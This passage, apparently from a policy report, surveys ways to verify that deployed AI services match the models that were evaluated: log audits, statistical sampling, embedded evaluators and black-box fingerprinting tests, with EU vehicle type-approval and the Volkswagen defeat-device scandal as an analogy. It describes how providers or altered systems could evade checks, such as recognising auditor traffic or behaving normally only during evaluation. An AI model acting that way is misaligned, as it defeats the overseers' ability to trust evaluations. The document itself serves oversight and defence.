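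Exact re-runs seem best for an auditor inside the company, who can use the same chips and software as the service. DiFR would suit an outside laboratory with different machines. Both methods require the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead uses a cryptographic proof of randomly chosen parts of a calculation, which the auditor can check in 46 seconds without the weights. But the provider needed 13.9 hours to produce the proof for one run of a 70-billion-parameter model.

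### How many requests to check

Suppose a share f of the traffic came from another system. A randomly chosen request misses it with probability 1 − f, so n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f),

which is roughly 3/f when f is small.

| Share of traffic from another system | Checks needed |
|---|---|
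| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | about 9,985 |
| 0.005% | about 59,900 |

Total traffic hardly affects the number of checks needed, so a service with a billion conversations needs no more than one with 10 million. The 0.03% row matches Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic affected by Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Cankaya uses an average of 6,000 tokens per request, including the prompt, and a model with 100 billion active weights. A GPU performing 400 trillion operations a second would take about three seconds per check, so 9,985 checks would take a little over eight GPU-hours and cost about $17 at $2 an hour.

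The formula assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only a share d of the substituted answers, f becomes f × d. Guo and colleagues give the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that catches 1% of those. The auditor then needs about 3,000 checks instead of 29.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 299 checks of an honest provider have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag. A perfect test would have the same chance of catching a provider that cheats on 1% of requests, so a single flag is weak evidence of cheating. The auditor should repeat each flagged check with an exact re-run, or decide in advance how many flags are too many.

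Pooling many answers to detect a subtle change has a different weakness, because it can miss a change that affects few requests. DiFR may need 5,000 tokens, or about eight answers of 600 tokens, to detect the 8-bit memory. If the provider used that memory for only 1% of requests, nearly all the pooled answers would be unaffected and would hide the difference.

### Changes aimed at particular users

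Random sampling works badly when a change affects very few people. Suppose Heron's provider gives a different system to one journalist, who has ten conversations that day. The auditor would have to re-run about 26% of the day's 10 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the journalist's. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, those 2.6 million checks would produce about 26 false alarms and, on average, fewer than three real hits.

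The provider could give the journalist different answers without using different weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes how software can raise or lower the probability of particular words while a model is answering, and can do so more strongly for people it classifies as receptive. Camargo presents this as technically possible, not as something providers are known to do. He also proves that an auditor can't tell from answers alone whether such a bias comes from the weights or the software around them. Re-running the request on the registered system could show that it wouldn't have given the answer, but only if the auditor picked that conversation.

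The auditor can improve the odds of finding an unapproved model version by sampling accounts as well as conversations. A program can also check the version recorded in every log entry against the approved list. This requires no re-running and would find any unapproved version that the provider had logged honestly. Re-runs are then needed mainly to test whether the recorded versions are correct.

If the provider has falsified the labels, the best protection is to let users ask for a check. The journalist could submit a receipt and have all ten conversations re-run. People who are unusually likely to be targeted, such as journalists, politicians and safety evaluators, could agree to have their conversations checked automatically.

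### Auditing without reading conversations

A full log contains medical questions, company secrets and private confessions. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring training runs. The auditor can't black out names before re-running a request, because changing the request changes the calculation and the result will no longer match the original.

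But a person doesn't have to read the text. A program could re-run the sampled requests on an isolated machine and report only the number of matches and the reference numbers of any failures. The auditor would inspect the program instead of the conversations. If an answer didn't match, the auditor could first check the version and settings, then ask the user for permission to read the answer.

Guo and colleagues avoid user data by having an auditor send its own questions from what looks like an ordinary account. The auditor then reveals itself and demands proof that the answers came from the promised model. They ran the proof step in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, where it took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. The constant record-keeping slowed the service by 1% or less.

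In tests, the method caught at least 1.3% of answers from 8-bit copies of 16-bit models and at least 42% of answers from smaller substitutes. The estimated false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation from tests on only thousands of answers. If an auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and four flags count as a failure, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests would have at least a 30% chance of failing each day and about a 0.002% chance of getting through a 30-day month.

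Testing with the auditor's own requests only works if the provider can't recognise the auditor, and it can't detect a change aimed at other users. It is a good way to look for widespread cost-cutting, but a safety regulator would also need to sample real traffic.

Deletion is easier to handle, because the provider can delete an old conversation and keep the entry's hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Each entry should include a secret random number, as the registry's commitments do, so that no one can guess a deleted conversation and confirm the guess against its hash. Auditors have to check conversations before their deletion date, which probably means checking a sample every day.

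### Who could do the work

*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work within an AI company, were the closest thing to such auditors in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) states that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team.

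Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require extensive redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

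These limits would weaken a log audit less. METR could publish the number of requests it checked and the number that failed without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic might still want to hide its batch sizes, chips and serving software, and outsiders would need those details to repeat the audit.

It is less clear whether METR's role includes this kind of check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says embedded evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. Amodei doesn't mention comparing deployed versions with evaluated ones. But Anthropic has promised not to change the weights behind a model ID, and METR could reasonably treat that as a commitment to verify. METR's two November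 reports were about AI speeding up AI research.

SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Staffing is the least serious of these problems for a log audit, because software runs most of the checks. A second evaluator could repeat the checks, so METR's social ties to the company would matter less. The lack of authority is harder to fix without a law, since a company could withdraw access just when the checks began to fail.

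In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay would matter more for a log audit than for a general risk assessment, because if the audit found a mismatch, people would keep using the mismatched system in the meantime. Each group works within an agreed scope, so it could check deployed versions only if that scope included access to the logs and the registered weights.

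Apollo Research had argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), while preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. It pointed out that tests of a final checkpoint can't show whether a company's monitoring covers all its deployments. A log audit also needs complete coverage, so the agreements should give evaluators the billing and hardware totals too.

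## Testing a deployed model from outside

Embedded evaluators can ask for logs and weights, but customers and most researchers can only send a service questions and study the answers. Such tests are cheap and need little or no help from the provider. They can address three different questions:

- Does the service behave like a trusted copy of the model?
- Has the service changed since the last test?
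- Which known model does it most resemble?

A safety regulator mainly needs an answer to the first question, but outsiders rarely have a trusted copy of a closed model to compare against. An evaluator can get around this by saving the model's answers to a fixed set of questions during the safety evaluation. If Heron 3's evaluators do this, anyone with the stored answers can later check whether the public service still responds the same way. Someone who starts monitoring after release can detect later changes, but the first reading may already come from a different system than the one evaluated.

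### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Even genuine copies of the same model don't always give identical answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several API services and to their own copies of two small models. They set the models to always choose the most probable word, but never got an exact match between a service and a local copy. A tester therefore has to collect many answers from both and compare how often different answers occur.

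*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, treated this as a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two sets of observations could come from the same source. The tester sends both systems the same prompts, typically 25 of them, and keeps the first 50 tokens of each answer. A program then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. The difference between the systems is

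D = A(copy, copy) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(copy, service),

where A is the average agreement for each kind of pair. If the systems are identical, D should be close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a coin flip. The trusted copy returns "heads" 70% of the time, and the service returns it 50% of the time. Two answers from the copy match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two answers from the service match 50% of the time, as do one from each. D is then 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

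To find out whether chance could explain this, the program mixes all the answers together, splits them into two random groups and calculates D again. It repeats this about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

*AgentProv* (2026), a later paper on auditing services for AI agents, reports that the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models. The flagged companies weren't necessarily cheating. Cai and colleagues note that even a reputable host's copy can be quite far from the reference on this measure, probably because hosts use different serving software.

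Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a more sensitive test, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends the service an ordinary prompt and keeps its single answer.
2. A local copy of the model answers the same prompt many times, say 100.
3. A program scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. At each step the local copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
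4. The program finds where the service's score falls among the local ones. If it is higher than 37 of the 100, its position is 0.37.
5. After repeating this for many prompts, the program tests whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to land anywhere. A quantized copy that tends to choose slightly less probable words would produce too many high positions. The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

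ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest position. Four positions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give an ω² of about 0.61. A matching model would exceed roughly 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the tester would reject the match. A real audit would use many more prompts.

Zhu and colleagues' test detected quantization, fine-tuning, hidden jailbreak prompts and complete replacements more reliably than Gao's test with the same number of API calls. Its prompts also look like normal traffic, which makes the audit harder to recognise. The main drawback is that the tester must run the model and read its token probabilities. Outsiders can do this only for models with public weights, but a regulator with access to a closed model's registered weights could also use the test.

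### Detecting a change

A tester can detect a change just by comparing a service's current outputs with its past ones. Some APIs return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to monitor APIs very cheaply. Its program sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of 5 to 20 candidate tokens.

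The log probabilities vary slightly between requests because of rounding, so the program averages each token's log probability separately for two periods. It then finds the absolute difference between the two values for each token and averages these differences across tokens. It can use random splits, as in Gao's test, to judge whether this average is larger than chance would produce.

One letter is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its predictions for almost any prompt. In tests on 290 modified copies of five small models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes.

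Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if the average shift exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each hourly test, an unchanged endpoint would have produced about 438 false alarms a year. A shift of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so smaller changes went unreported.

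They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with public weights. Part of this imbalance arises because companies that mainly serve open-weight models accounted for about 31 of the 43 endpoint-years of data. But open-weight models also had a higher rate of suspected changes, about 1.1 per endpoint-year compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, Azure and xAI. Customers of a hosted open-weight model therefore can't assume that it stays the same, even though anyone can download a fixed copy.

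The causes of these changes are mostly unknown. In one case the words changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had altered the tokenizer. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

This method is limited mainly because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Providers can also obstruct it in other ways. For example, in September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

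In February 2026, some of the same researchers published a method that needs only the text of the answers (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. To find them, the method sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that don't always get the same answer. It then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to establish a baseline.

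Ties are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences in score. If two tokens' scores differ by Δ, the higher-scoring token is exp(Δ/T) times as likely as the other, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each have a 50% chance. If an update raises one token's score by 0.05, that token becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other, and the service returns it more than 99% of the time.

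Each later check uses five prompts, asked three times each. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to a prompt with two equally likely answers 25% of the time, so using a single prompt would cause many false alarms. If the answers are independent, this would happen on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. This match confirms that the method can detect a real replacement, but the other seven changes had no direct confirmation.

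Testers can't find border inputs on every service. A separate search of 131 endpoints found at least one on 78% of them. The researchers couldn't use the method on two endpoints serving OpenAI's open-weight models because the service hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token the model produced.

### Identifying the model

Models have characteristic habits when asked to choose at random. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models ten tasks in each of four languages, asking for random numbers, letters, colours, animals and similar items. Each model's 40 sets of answers serve as its fingerprint. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

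To check a service's claim about which model it runs, a program measures how far the service's answers are from the claimed model's stored fingerprint, and accepts the claim if the distance is below a limit. A lower limit accepts fewer substitutes but rejects more honest services. With all 40 sets, both error rates are 7.3% at the limit where they are equal.

A test with a 7.3% error rate is good enough for choosing which services to investigate, but not for accusing one of fraud. If 50 of 1,000 services had substituted another model, the test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 honest services, so 60% of the flags would be wrong.

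Bruckner also compared models offered under the same name by different providers. In 10 of 34 pairs, the two services differed more than even two different models would be expected to. One endpoint sold as a company's own flagship model was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. This strongly suggests a connection, but the test measures behaviour and can't prove that the weights are the same.

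*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a test of resellers ("relays"). Testers ask each of five multiple-choice questions 50 times. In one, the model picks a random number from a list. The testers compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the developer's official service, or from their own copy of the model if the weights are public.

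A standard chi-squared test gives a *p-value* for each question, the chance of seeing at least this large a difference if the services are the same. The program then combines the five values by averaging

tan[π × (0.5 − p)].

The test converts each question's p-value into a number, and a very small p-value becomes a very large number, so one revealing question can decide the result. P-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 become about 318, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average, about 64, corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.005, so the test would flag this service even though four of the five questions gave no evidence of a different model. This helps if a reseller recognises only some of the questions and sends those to the genuine model.

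Miao and colleagues ran the test on every ordered pair from 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 240 possible substitutions. The test clearly separated honest services from substitutes, even when both models came from the same company. The program could also use stored fingerprints to estimate which model a reseller had used and for what share of requests. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, the typical error in the estimated share was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question, and 3 with 200.

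But the test also reacts to changes in settings. The researchers kept the model the same and tried 26 changes, from a neutral system prompt to a much lower temperature. For three of the four models, some minor changes often made the test reject the model. A rejected reseller may therefore be selling the right model with an extra prompt. Such a false accusation would matter in a contract dispute, but it is less of a problem for a safety check, because the extra prompt also makes the service different from the evaluated system.

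The published costs and error rates come from different experiments, so they don't give a strict ranking:

| Method | Requests | Cost | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's two-sample test, as a change detector | 25 an hour | $146 a year | AUROC 0.67 on small changes |
| Algebra questions from the MMLU knowledge test | 100 an hour | $332 a year | AUROC 0.88 on the same changes |
| Log probabilities | 1 an hour | $0.14 a year | AUROC 0.92 on the same changes |
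| Border inputs | 15 an hour | $2.20 a year | AUROC 0.90 on a wider set of changes |
| Bruckner's fingerprint, short version | About 120 per check | About 2 cents | Both error rates 10.6% |
| Miao's reseller test | 250 per check | 0.3 to 4.8 cents | More than 99.5% of decisions correct for four claimed models |

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Gao's test does better at temperature zero, where it had an AUROC of 0.88 for $67 a year in a second comparison. Miao's reseller test also needs 5,000 reference requests for each model, which cost up to 96 cents, but testers can reuse the reference.

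### Subtle changes and recognised tests

Most of the good results above are for complete replacements, or for changes that affect every request. Cai and colleagues tested harder cases. They trained programs to recognise a model from its writing style, using 10,000 answers from each version. In earlier work, this approach had reached about 98% accuracy on unrelated models, but its accuracy in separating full-precision models from 8-bit copies was about 50%, the same as guessing.

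Asking the model what it is works even less well. Models often give their family name correctly, but direct questions about their size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. Another company's model usually passed this test as Llama when a system prompt told it that it was Llama.

Gao's test is also weaker when a provider mixes models. When an 8-bit copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged it only about as often as it would wrongly flag the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities are much more informative but not always stable across machines. Many providers don't offer them.

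A provider that wants to give testers the genuine model can easily spot someone who asks for a random number 50 times in a row, particularly if the exact prompt is in a published paper. Testers can reword the questions and spread them over several accounts and days. Zhu's ordinary prompts are harder to recognise, but they don't help if the provider knows the tester's account.

Judging the quality of a deployed system's answers is a poor way to check whether it is the system that was evaluated. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered one component of an AI system at a time: the model, system prompt, tools, retrieval, supporting software or the program that edits finished answers. They scored 7,560 examples from altered and unaltered systems. Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' outputs, and GPT-5-nano, the strongest AI judge they used, accepted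 94.1%.

The judge worked as intended, since most of the outputs were still correct and a better judge is better at recognising correct work. In one case the replacement model scored higher than the original (100% against 92.8%). When the researchers instead asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of a changed system, it flagged 54.0% of the unaltered system's outputs and 52.6% of those produced with an altered prompt.

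Tests worked better when they targeted the behaviour that had changed. After a change to the editing program, about 62% of outputs still passed the rules, but none passed on tasks that checked whether the system would protect a secret. A tester who knows which component might change can therefore do much better than one who runs a general benchmark.

Comparing manifest hashes caught every change to a listed component but missed every change to an unlisted one. For example, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, but the manifest didn't list the temperature, so all the hashes still matched. The comparison also flagged a rewording of the prompt that didn't affect the system's decisions.

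### A limit on what answers can show

Su and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every test based only on answers to randomly chosen prompts. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). For N independent answers,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ Nε.

We can show this by replacing the original system's N answers with the altered system's, one at a time. Each replacement changes the chance of an alarm by at most ε, so all N together change it by at most Nε.

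If ε is 0.001 and N is 100, the limit is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the change at most 15% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time would take at least 900 answers, and could take far more. The general-purpose test in the proof needs about 7.4 million answers to guarantee this.

If ε is zero, collecting more answers will not help. But ε depends on the prompts, so testers can improve their chances by choosing prompts well. Border inputs work because a tiny change in the weights causes a large difference in the model's answers to them. Log probabilities help because they give testers much more information per response than a single word does.

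Choosing good prompts is much harder when nobody knows what has changed. Su and colleagues showed that an altered system can behave normally throughout an evaluation and still cause harm on inputs the evaluation doesn't include.

### Permission to test

Testers may also be breaking their contract with the provider. Abraham and Bucknall count six developers' terms as restrictive. Cohere's are the most direct, banning use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict work on competing products, in terms that could also cover benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, also bans benchmarking. Cohere had the second-highest score on Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure scorecard, so a company can publish a lot about its models while restricting the tests that would check what it publishes.

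The broader clauses may never stop an academic from sending 250 short questions. But a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result could lose access, and a university's lawyers may advise against taking that risk. The restrictions also affect rival developers, who have the skill and motive to find problems but are clearly competitors.

Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing done for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. But if testers had to notify the provider beforehand, it could prepare a special response, so the notice should come after the test. A ban on commercial purposes could also exclude paid auditors and businesses checking a supplier, who may be the most likely to test regularly.

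Protecting testers from lawsuits wouldn't be enough if the provider could still close their accounts. The law would also have to forbid retaliation for qualifying tests, while letting providers limit unusually heavy traffic and block real attacks.

### Good uses for outside tests

Outside tests are best suited to checking resellers and hosts. These companies save much money by substituting a model only if it is noticeably cheaper and answers many of the requests, which makes the substitution easier to detect. Buyers can usually get a trusted reference from the developer, and a check costs a few cents. A buyer could run one before signing a contract and repeat it at random times. If a service fails the check, the buyer should first rule out different settings as the cause, then ask for an explanation or change supplier.

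They are also useful as an alarm for unannounced changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, a regulator could check 100 endpoints every hour with border inputs for about $220 a year. It could compare the dates of the alarms with each provider's change log. If the monitored service used the same prompt as Heron 3's web app, an alarm on 17 November would fit change 0187, which shortened the web app's answers that day. An alarm a week later with no matching entry would give the regulator a reason to ask for the missing record. Like Facchini's audits and the ICML paper's probes, the alarm wouldn't identify the cause.

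Passing an outside test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A pass makes a crude substitution unlikely, but it can't establish that Heron 3's filters, prompt and weights all match the evaluated system. For that, a regulator would still need the hashes, attestation or log audits, especially if it suspects the provider is hiding a change.

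## Production and in-service checks in vehicle type-approval

Outside tests can show that a service has changed, and company records can help explain why. Car regulators use both kinds of evidence in a process called *type-approval*. They test sample cars before approving a design, inspect the factory, test new cars as they leave it, and later test cars that customers have been driving.

The UN's 1958 Agreement lets countries accept one another's vehicle approvals without repeating the tests. Its revised English text appears in Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Overeenkomst betreffende het aannemen van eenvormige technische eisen voor wielvoertuigen*, a Dutch government publication. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) governs cars, vans, lorries and buses sold in the European Union.

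Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the Larch, an invented diesel car, in the EU. It faces five kinds of check:

| Check | Who chooses the cars | Who pays | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tests | The manufacturer, which must supply cars that represent the type | The manufacturer, through fees | No approval, and no second application for that type elsewhere in the EU |
| Factory assessment | Nobody; the authority inspects procedures | The manufacturer, through fees | No approval |
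| Conformity of production | The manufacturer for routine tests; an inspector for extra ones | The manufacturer, directly and through fees | More tests, then corrected production or loss of the approval |
| In-service conformity | Whoever runs the test | The manufacturer for its own tests and, through fees, for a minimum number of the authority's | An investigation, then repairs or a recall |
| Market surveillance | A national surveillance authority or the European Commission | The public body, though countries can recover the cost through fees | Repairs, a recall or removal from sale |

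### Approving the design and the factory

The manufacturer applies to an approval authority in one EU country, and a designated laboratory tests the sample cars. Where the rules allow a range for a test condition, such as temperature, the laboratory can choose any value within it, which makes it harder to tune a car to one exact test.

The authority must also check that the factory can keep making the same car. Under the 1958 Agreement, it can inspect the factory's quality system, rely on another country's inspection, or accept a certificate for ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. It then agrees a written control plan with the manufacturer, covering what the factory will test and how often. A good quality system makes a production fault more likely to be found, though it doesn't prove that the Larch is clean.

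The manufacturer chooses which country's authority to use and pays it, so authorities have a reason to be lenient. The ban on reapplying elsewhere after a refusal weakens that incentive. The European Commission also reviews each active authority, normally once every five years, and checks a random sample of its approvals. An AI regulator funded by developers' fees would need similar supervision.

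Every finished Larch gets a *certificate of conformity*, in which the manufacturer states that this particular car matches the approved type. Since July 2026, EU countries have had to let the public look up the certificate by the car's identification number. Abraham and Bucknall found no AI developer that offered a comparable way to link an API response to an evaluation.

### Conformity of production

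*Conformity of production* means that the cars leaving the factory match the approved type. The manufacturer runs most of the tests itself, following the control plan, and keeps the results. If a sample fails, the manufacturer has to test more cars and correct the production line.

The authority reviews these controls at least every three years, or more often if it sees a higher risk. Its inspector can read the test records and pick cars at random for testing. The minimum number of cars can depend on the manufacturer's own results, so a poor record can lead to more tests. EU inspectors must also set test conditions at random within the permitted range, and they can examine the car's software.

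Under the 1958 Agreement, a country that finds faulty cars approved by another country's authority reports them to that authority. If the cars fail a technical requirement, the authority normally has three months to get the fault fixed, which can be extended by three more. If the fault still isn't fixed, the authority must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. Other countries can ban sales in the meantime.

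### Testing customers' cars

A Larch could leave the factory in perfect order and still pollute more as its pollution controls wear out. *In-service conformity* tests check for this in cars that people already own. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022) is a draft of the detailed method for cars approved under the Euro 6 pollution limits. The Commission adopted a regulation with the same title in February 2023, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2024).

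Testing every model separately would cost too much, so the rules group cars into *families*. For exhaust tests, a family contains cars with similar engines and pollution controls, even if their bodies or brands differ. The manufacturer must begin a new check of each family within two years of the last one. The authority must check at least 5% of each manufacturer's families every year, or at least two, in the laboratory and on the road.

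If a manufacturer has 60 vehicle families, an authority that tests 5% of them a year tests three, and would need 20 years to test them all. It therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's own tests, which it audits annually. It also uses warranty claims and roadside measurements to pick the riskiest families, and can add others at random. Other countries' authorities, the Commission and qualified outside groups can test any family.

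The tester must select cars that have been well maintained. Owners answer questions about fuel, repairs and racing without being told how their answers affect the selection. A former taxi can be tested, but a car with an unauthorised power increase or an incomplete service history can't. These exclusions are fair to the manufacturer, but they mean that the results apply only to well-kept cars.

**How many cars to test.** The tester starts with three cars and adds more only if the result is unclear. This is *sequential sampling*. For types approved since January 2020, the European Commission draft gives these limits:

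| Cars tested | Family passes if this many fail | Test another car | Family fails if this many fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1–2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 5 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| 6 | 0–1 | 2–4 | 5 or more |
| 7 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5 or more |
| 8 | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| 9 | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6 or more |
| 10 | 0–5 | None | 6 or more |

Cars far over the emissions limit count for more. A family fails if two cars emit at least 1.3 times the limit, or if one emits at least 2.5 times the limit.

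The Larch's limit for nitrogen oxides is 80 milligrams per kilometre. Suppose the first three cars emit 71, 84 and 76. One has failed, so the tester needs a fourth, which emits 92. Two failures out of four leave the result undecided, so the tester measures three more cars. They emit 78, 74 and 69, and the family passes with two failures out of seven. If the two failing cars had emitted 109 and 112, both would have exceeded 1.3 times the limit (104), and the family would have failed after four cars. The family would also have failed if any single car had emitted 200 or more.

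If the manufacturer sells 150,000 cars from the Larch's family in the EU each year, it has to do this twice for the laboratory test, using cars driven in different climates or used in different ways, for a total of 6 to 20 cars.

The chart is quite forgiving. Suppose each car independently has a probability p of exceeding the limit by a small amount, and let q = 1 − p. Adding up every route to a pass gives

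P(pass) = q³ + 3pq³ + 6p²q⁵ + 18p³q⁶ + 54p⁴q⁶ + 108p⁵q⁵.

The earlier terms cover families that pass after three, four, seven and nine cars, and the last two cover those that pass after ten. If 20% of the cars would fail, the family passes about 97% of the time. That falls to about 55% if half would fail, and to about 4% if 80% would. The method is therefore good at finding a design that makes most cars pollute too much, but it rarely finds a fault that affects one car in five.

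The tester can't drop an inconvenient result. It has to tell the authority before the first test, report every test, and enter the results in the order it ran the tests. The change plan for Heron 3 has a similar rule for failed prompt edits.

After a failed sample, the authority has 10 working days to open an investigation and 60 to finish it. The manufacturer then has 45 to propose repairs, and the authority has 15 to approve them. If everyone uses the full time, repairs begin after 26 weeks. Countries must get at least 90% of the affected cars repaired within two years.

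Euro 7, the next set of limits, has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026. For these newer cars, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026) extends in-service checks until ten years after the last car in a family gets its certificate. It also adds tests of how well batteries last in electric and plug-in hybrid cars.

### Market surveillance

The approval authority could miss a fault in its own work, or prefer not to find one. EU countries must therefore have a separate *market surveillance* authority, which can belong to the same organisation but must operate independently. The Commission also runs tests, but can't use the laboratory that did the original approval test.

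Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country with 2.8 million registrations needs 70 tests, at least 14 of them full emissions tests. A country with 120,000 registrations needs five, because the formula gives only three. At 12 million registrations a year, the EU would need about 300 tests.

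That is a tiny sample, but cars of one type share a design, so a handful of tests can expose a fault in hundreds of thousands of cars. Which types are tested matters more than how many cars are, and authorities have to consider risk, complaints and the results of qualified outside testers when choosing. The Commission can order production cars from a manufacturer, for fair compensation, or borrow a registered car if its owner agrees.

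The EU requires manufacturers to give qualified outside testers the settings they need to repeat the approval tests. AI companies, by contrast, often restrict benchmarking in their terms of service.

### The diesel scandal

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The cars sold matched those regulators had approved, so comparing parts or software versions would not have exposed the problem. EU law already banned such devices, but its laboratory tests couldn't catch software that detected the test. The EU then added on-road tests to the approval process and strengthened its checks on cars already in use.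 A recital of the 2018 regulation, reproduced by EU Monitor, attributes the need for reform to "recent problems".

Tests after approval found more failures. In June 2018 Germany's vehicle authority ordered Daimler to recall Mercedes diesels with prohibited software, in a case covering about 774,000 vehicles across Europe. But the recall came from an investigation prompted by the scandal, before the 2018 regulation applied, so it doesn't show how often the newer routine checks find failures.

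Authorities must now publish their in-service results every year, and the Commission must report what its own tests find. Even a complete count of failures would be hard to interpret, because authorities pick the types they suspect. A high failure rate could mean that they choose well rather than that cars are getting worse. Authorities could make the figures much more useful by reporting results for randomly chosen families separately.

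Euro 7 also changes what authorities look for in surveillance tests. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), they should use a variety of tests to find cars that detect test conditions and change their behaviour in a way the manufacturer didn't document. They compare the results with special thresholds instead of the ordinary pollution limits.

### Software updates and approval numbers

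A manufacturer can now change a car by software update alone, years after selling it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) deals with this by regulating both the manufacturer's update process and the software in each type of car.

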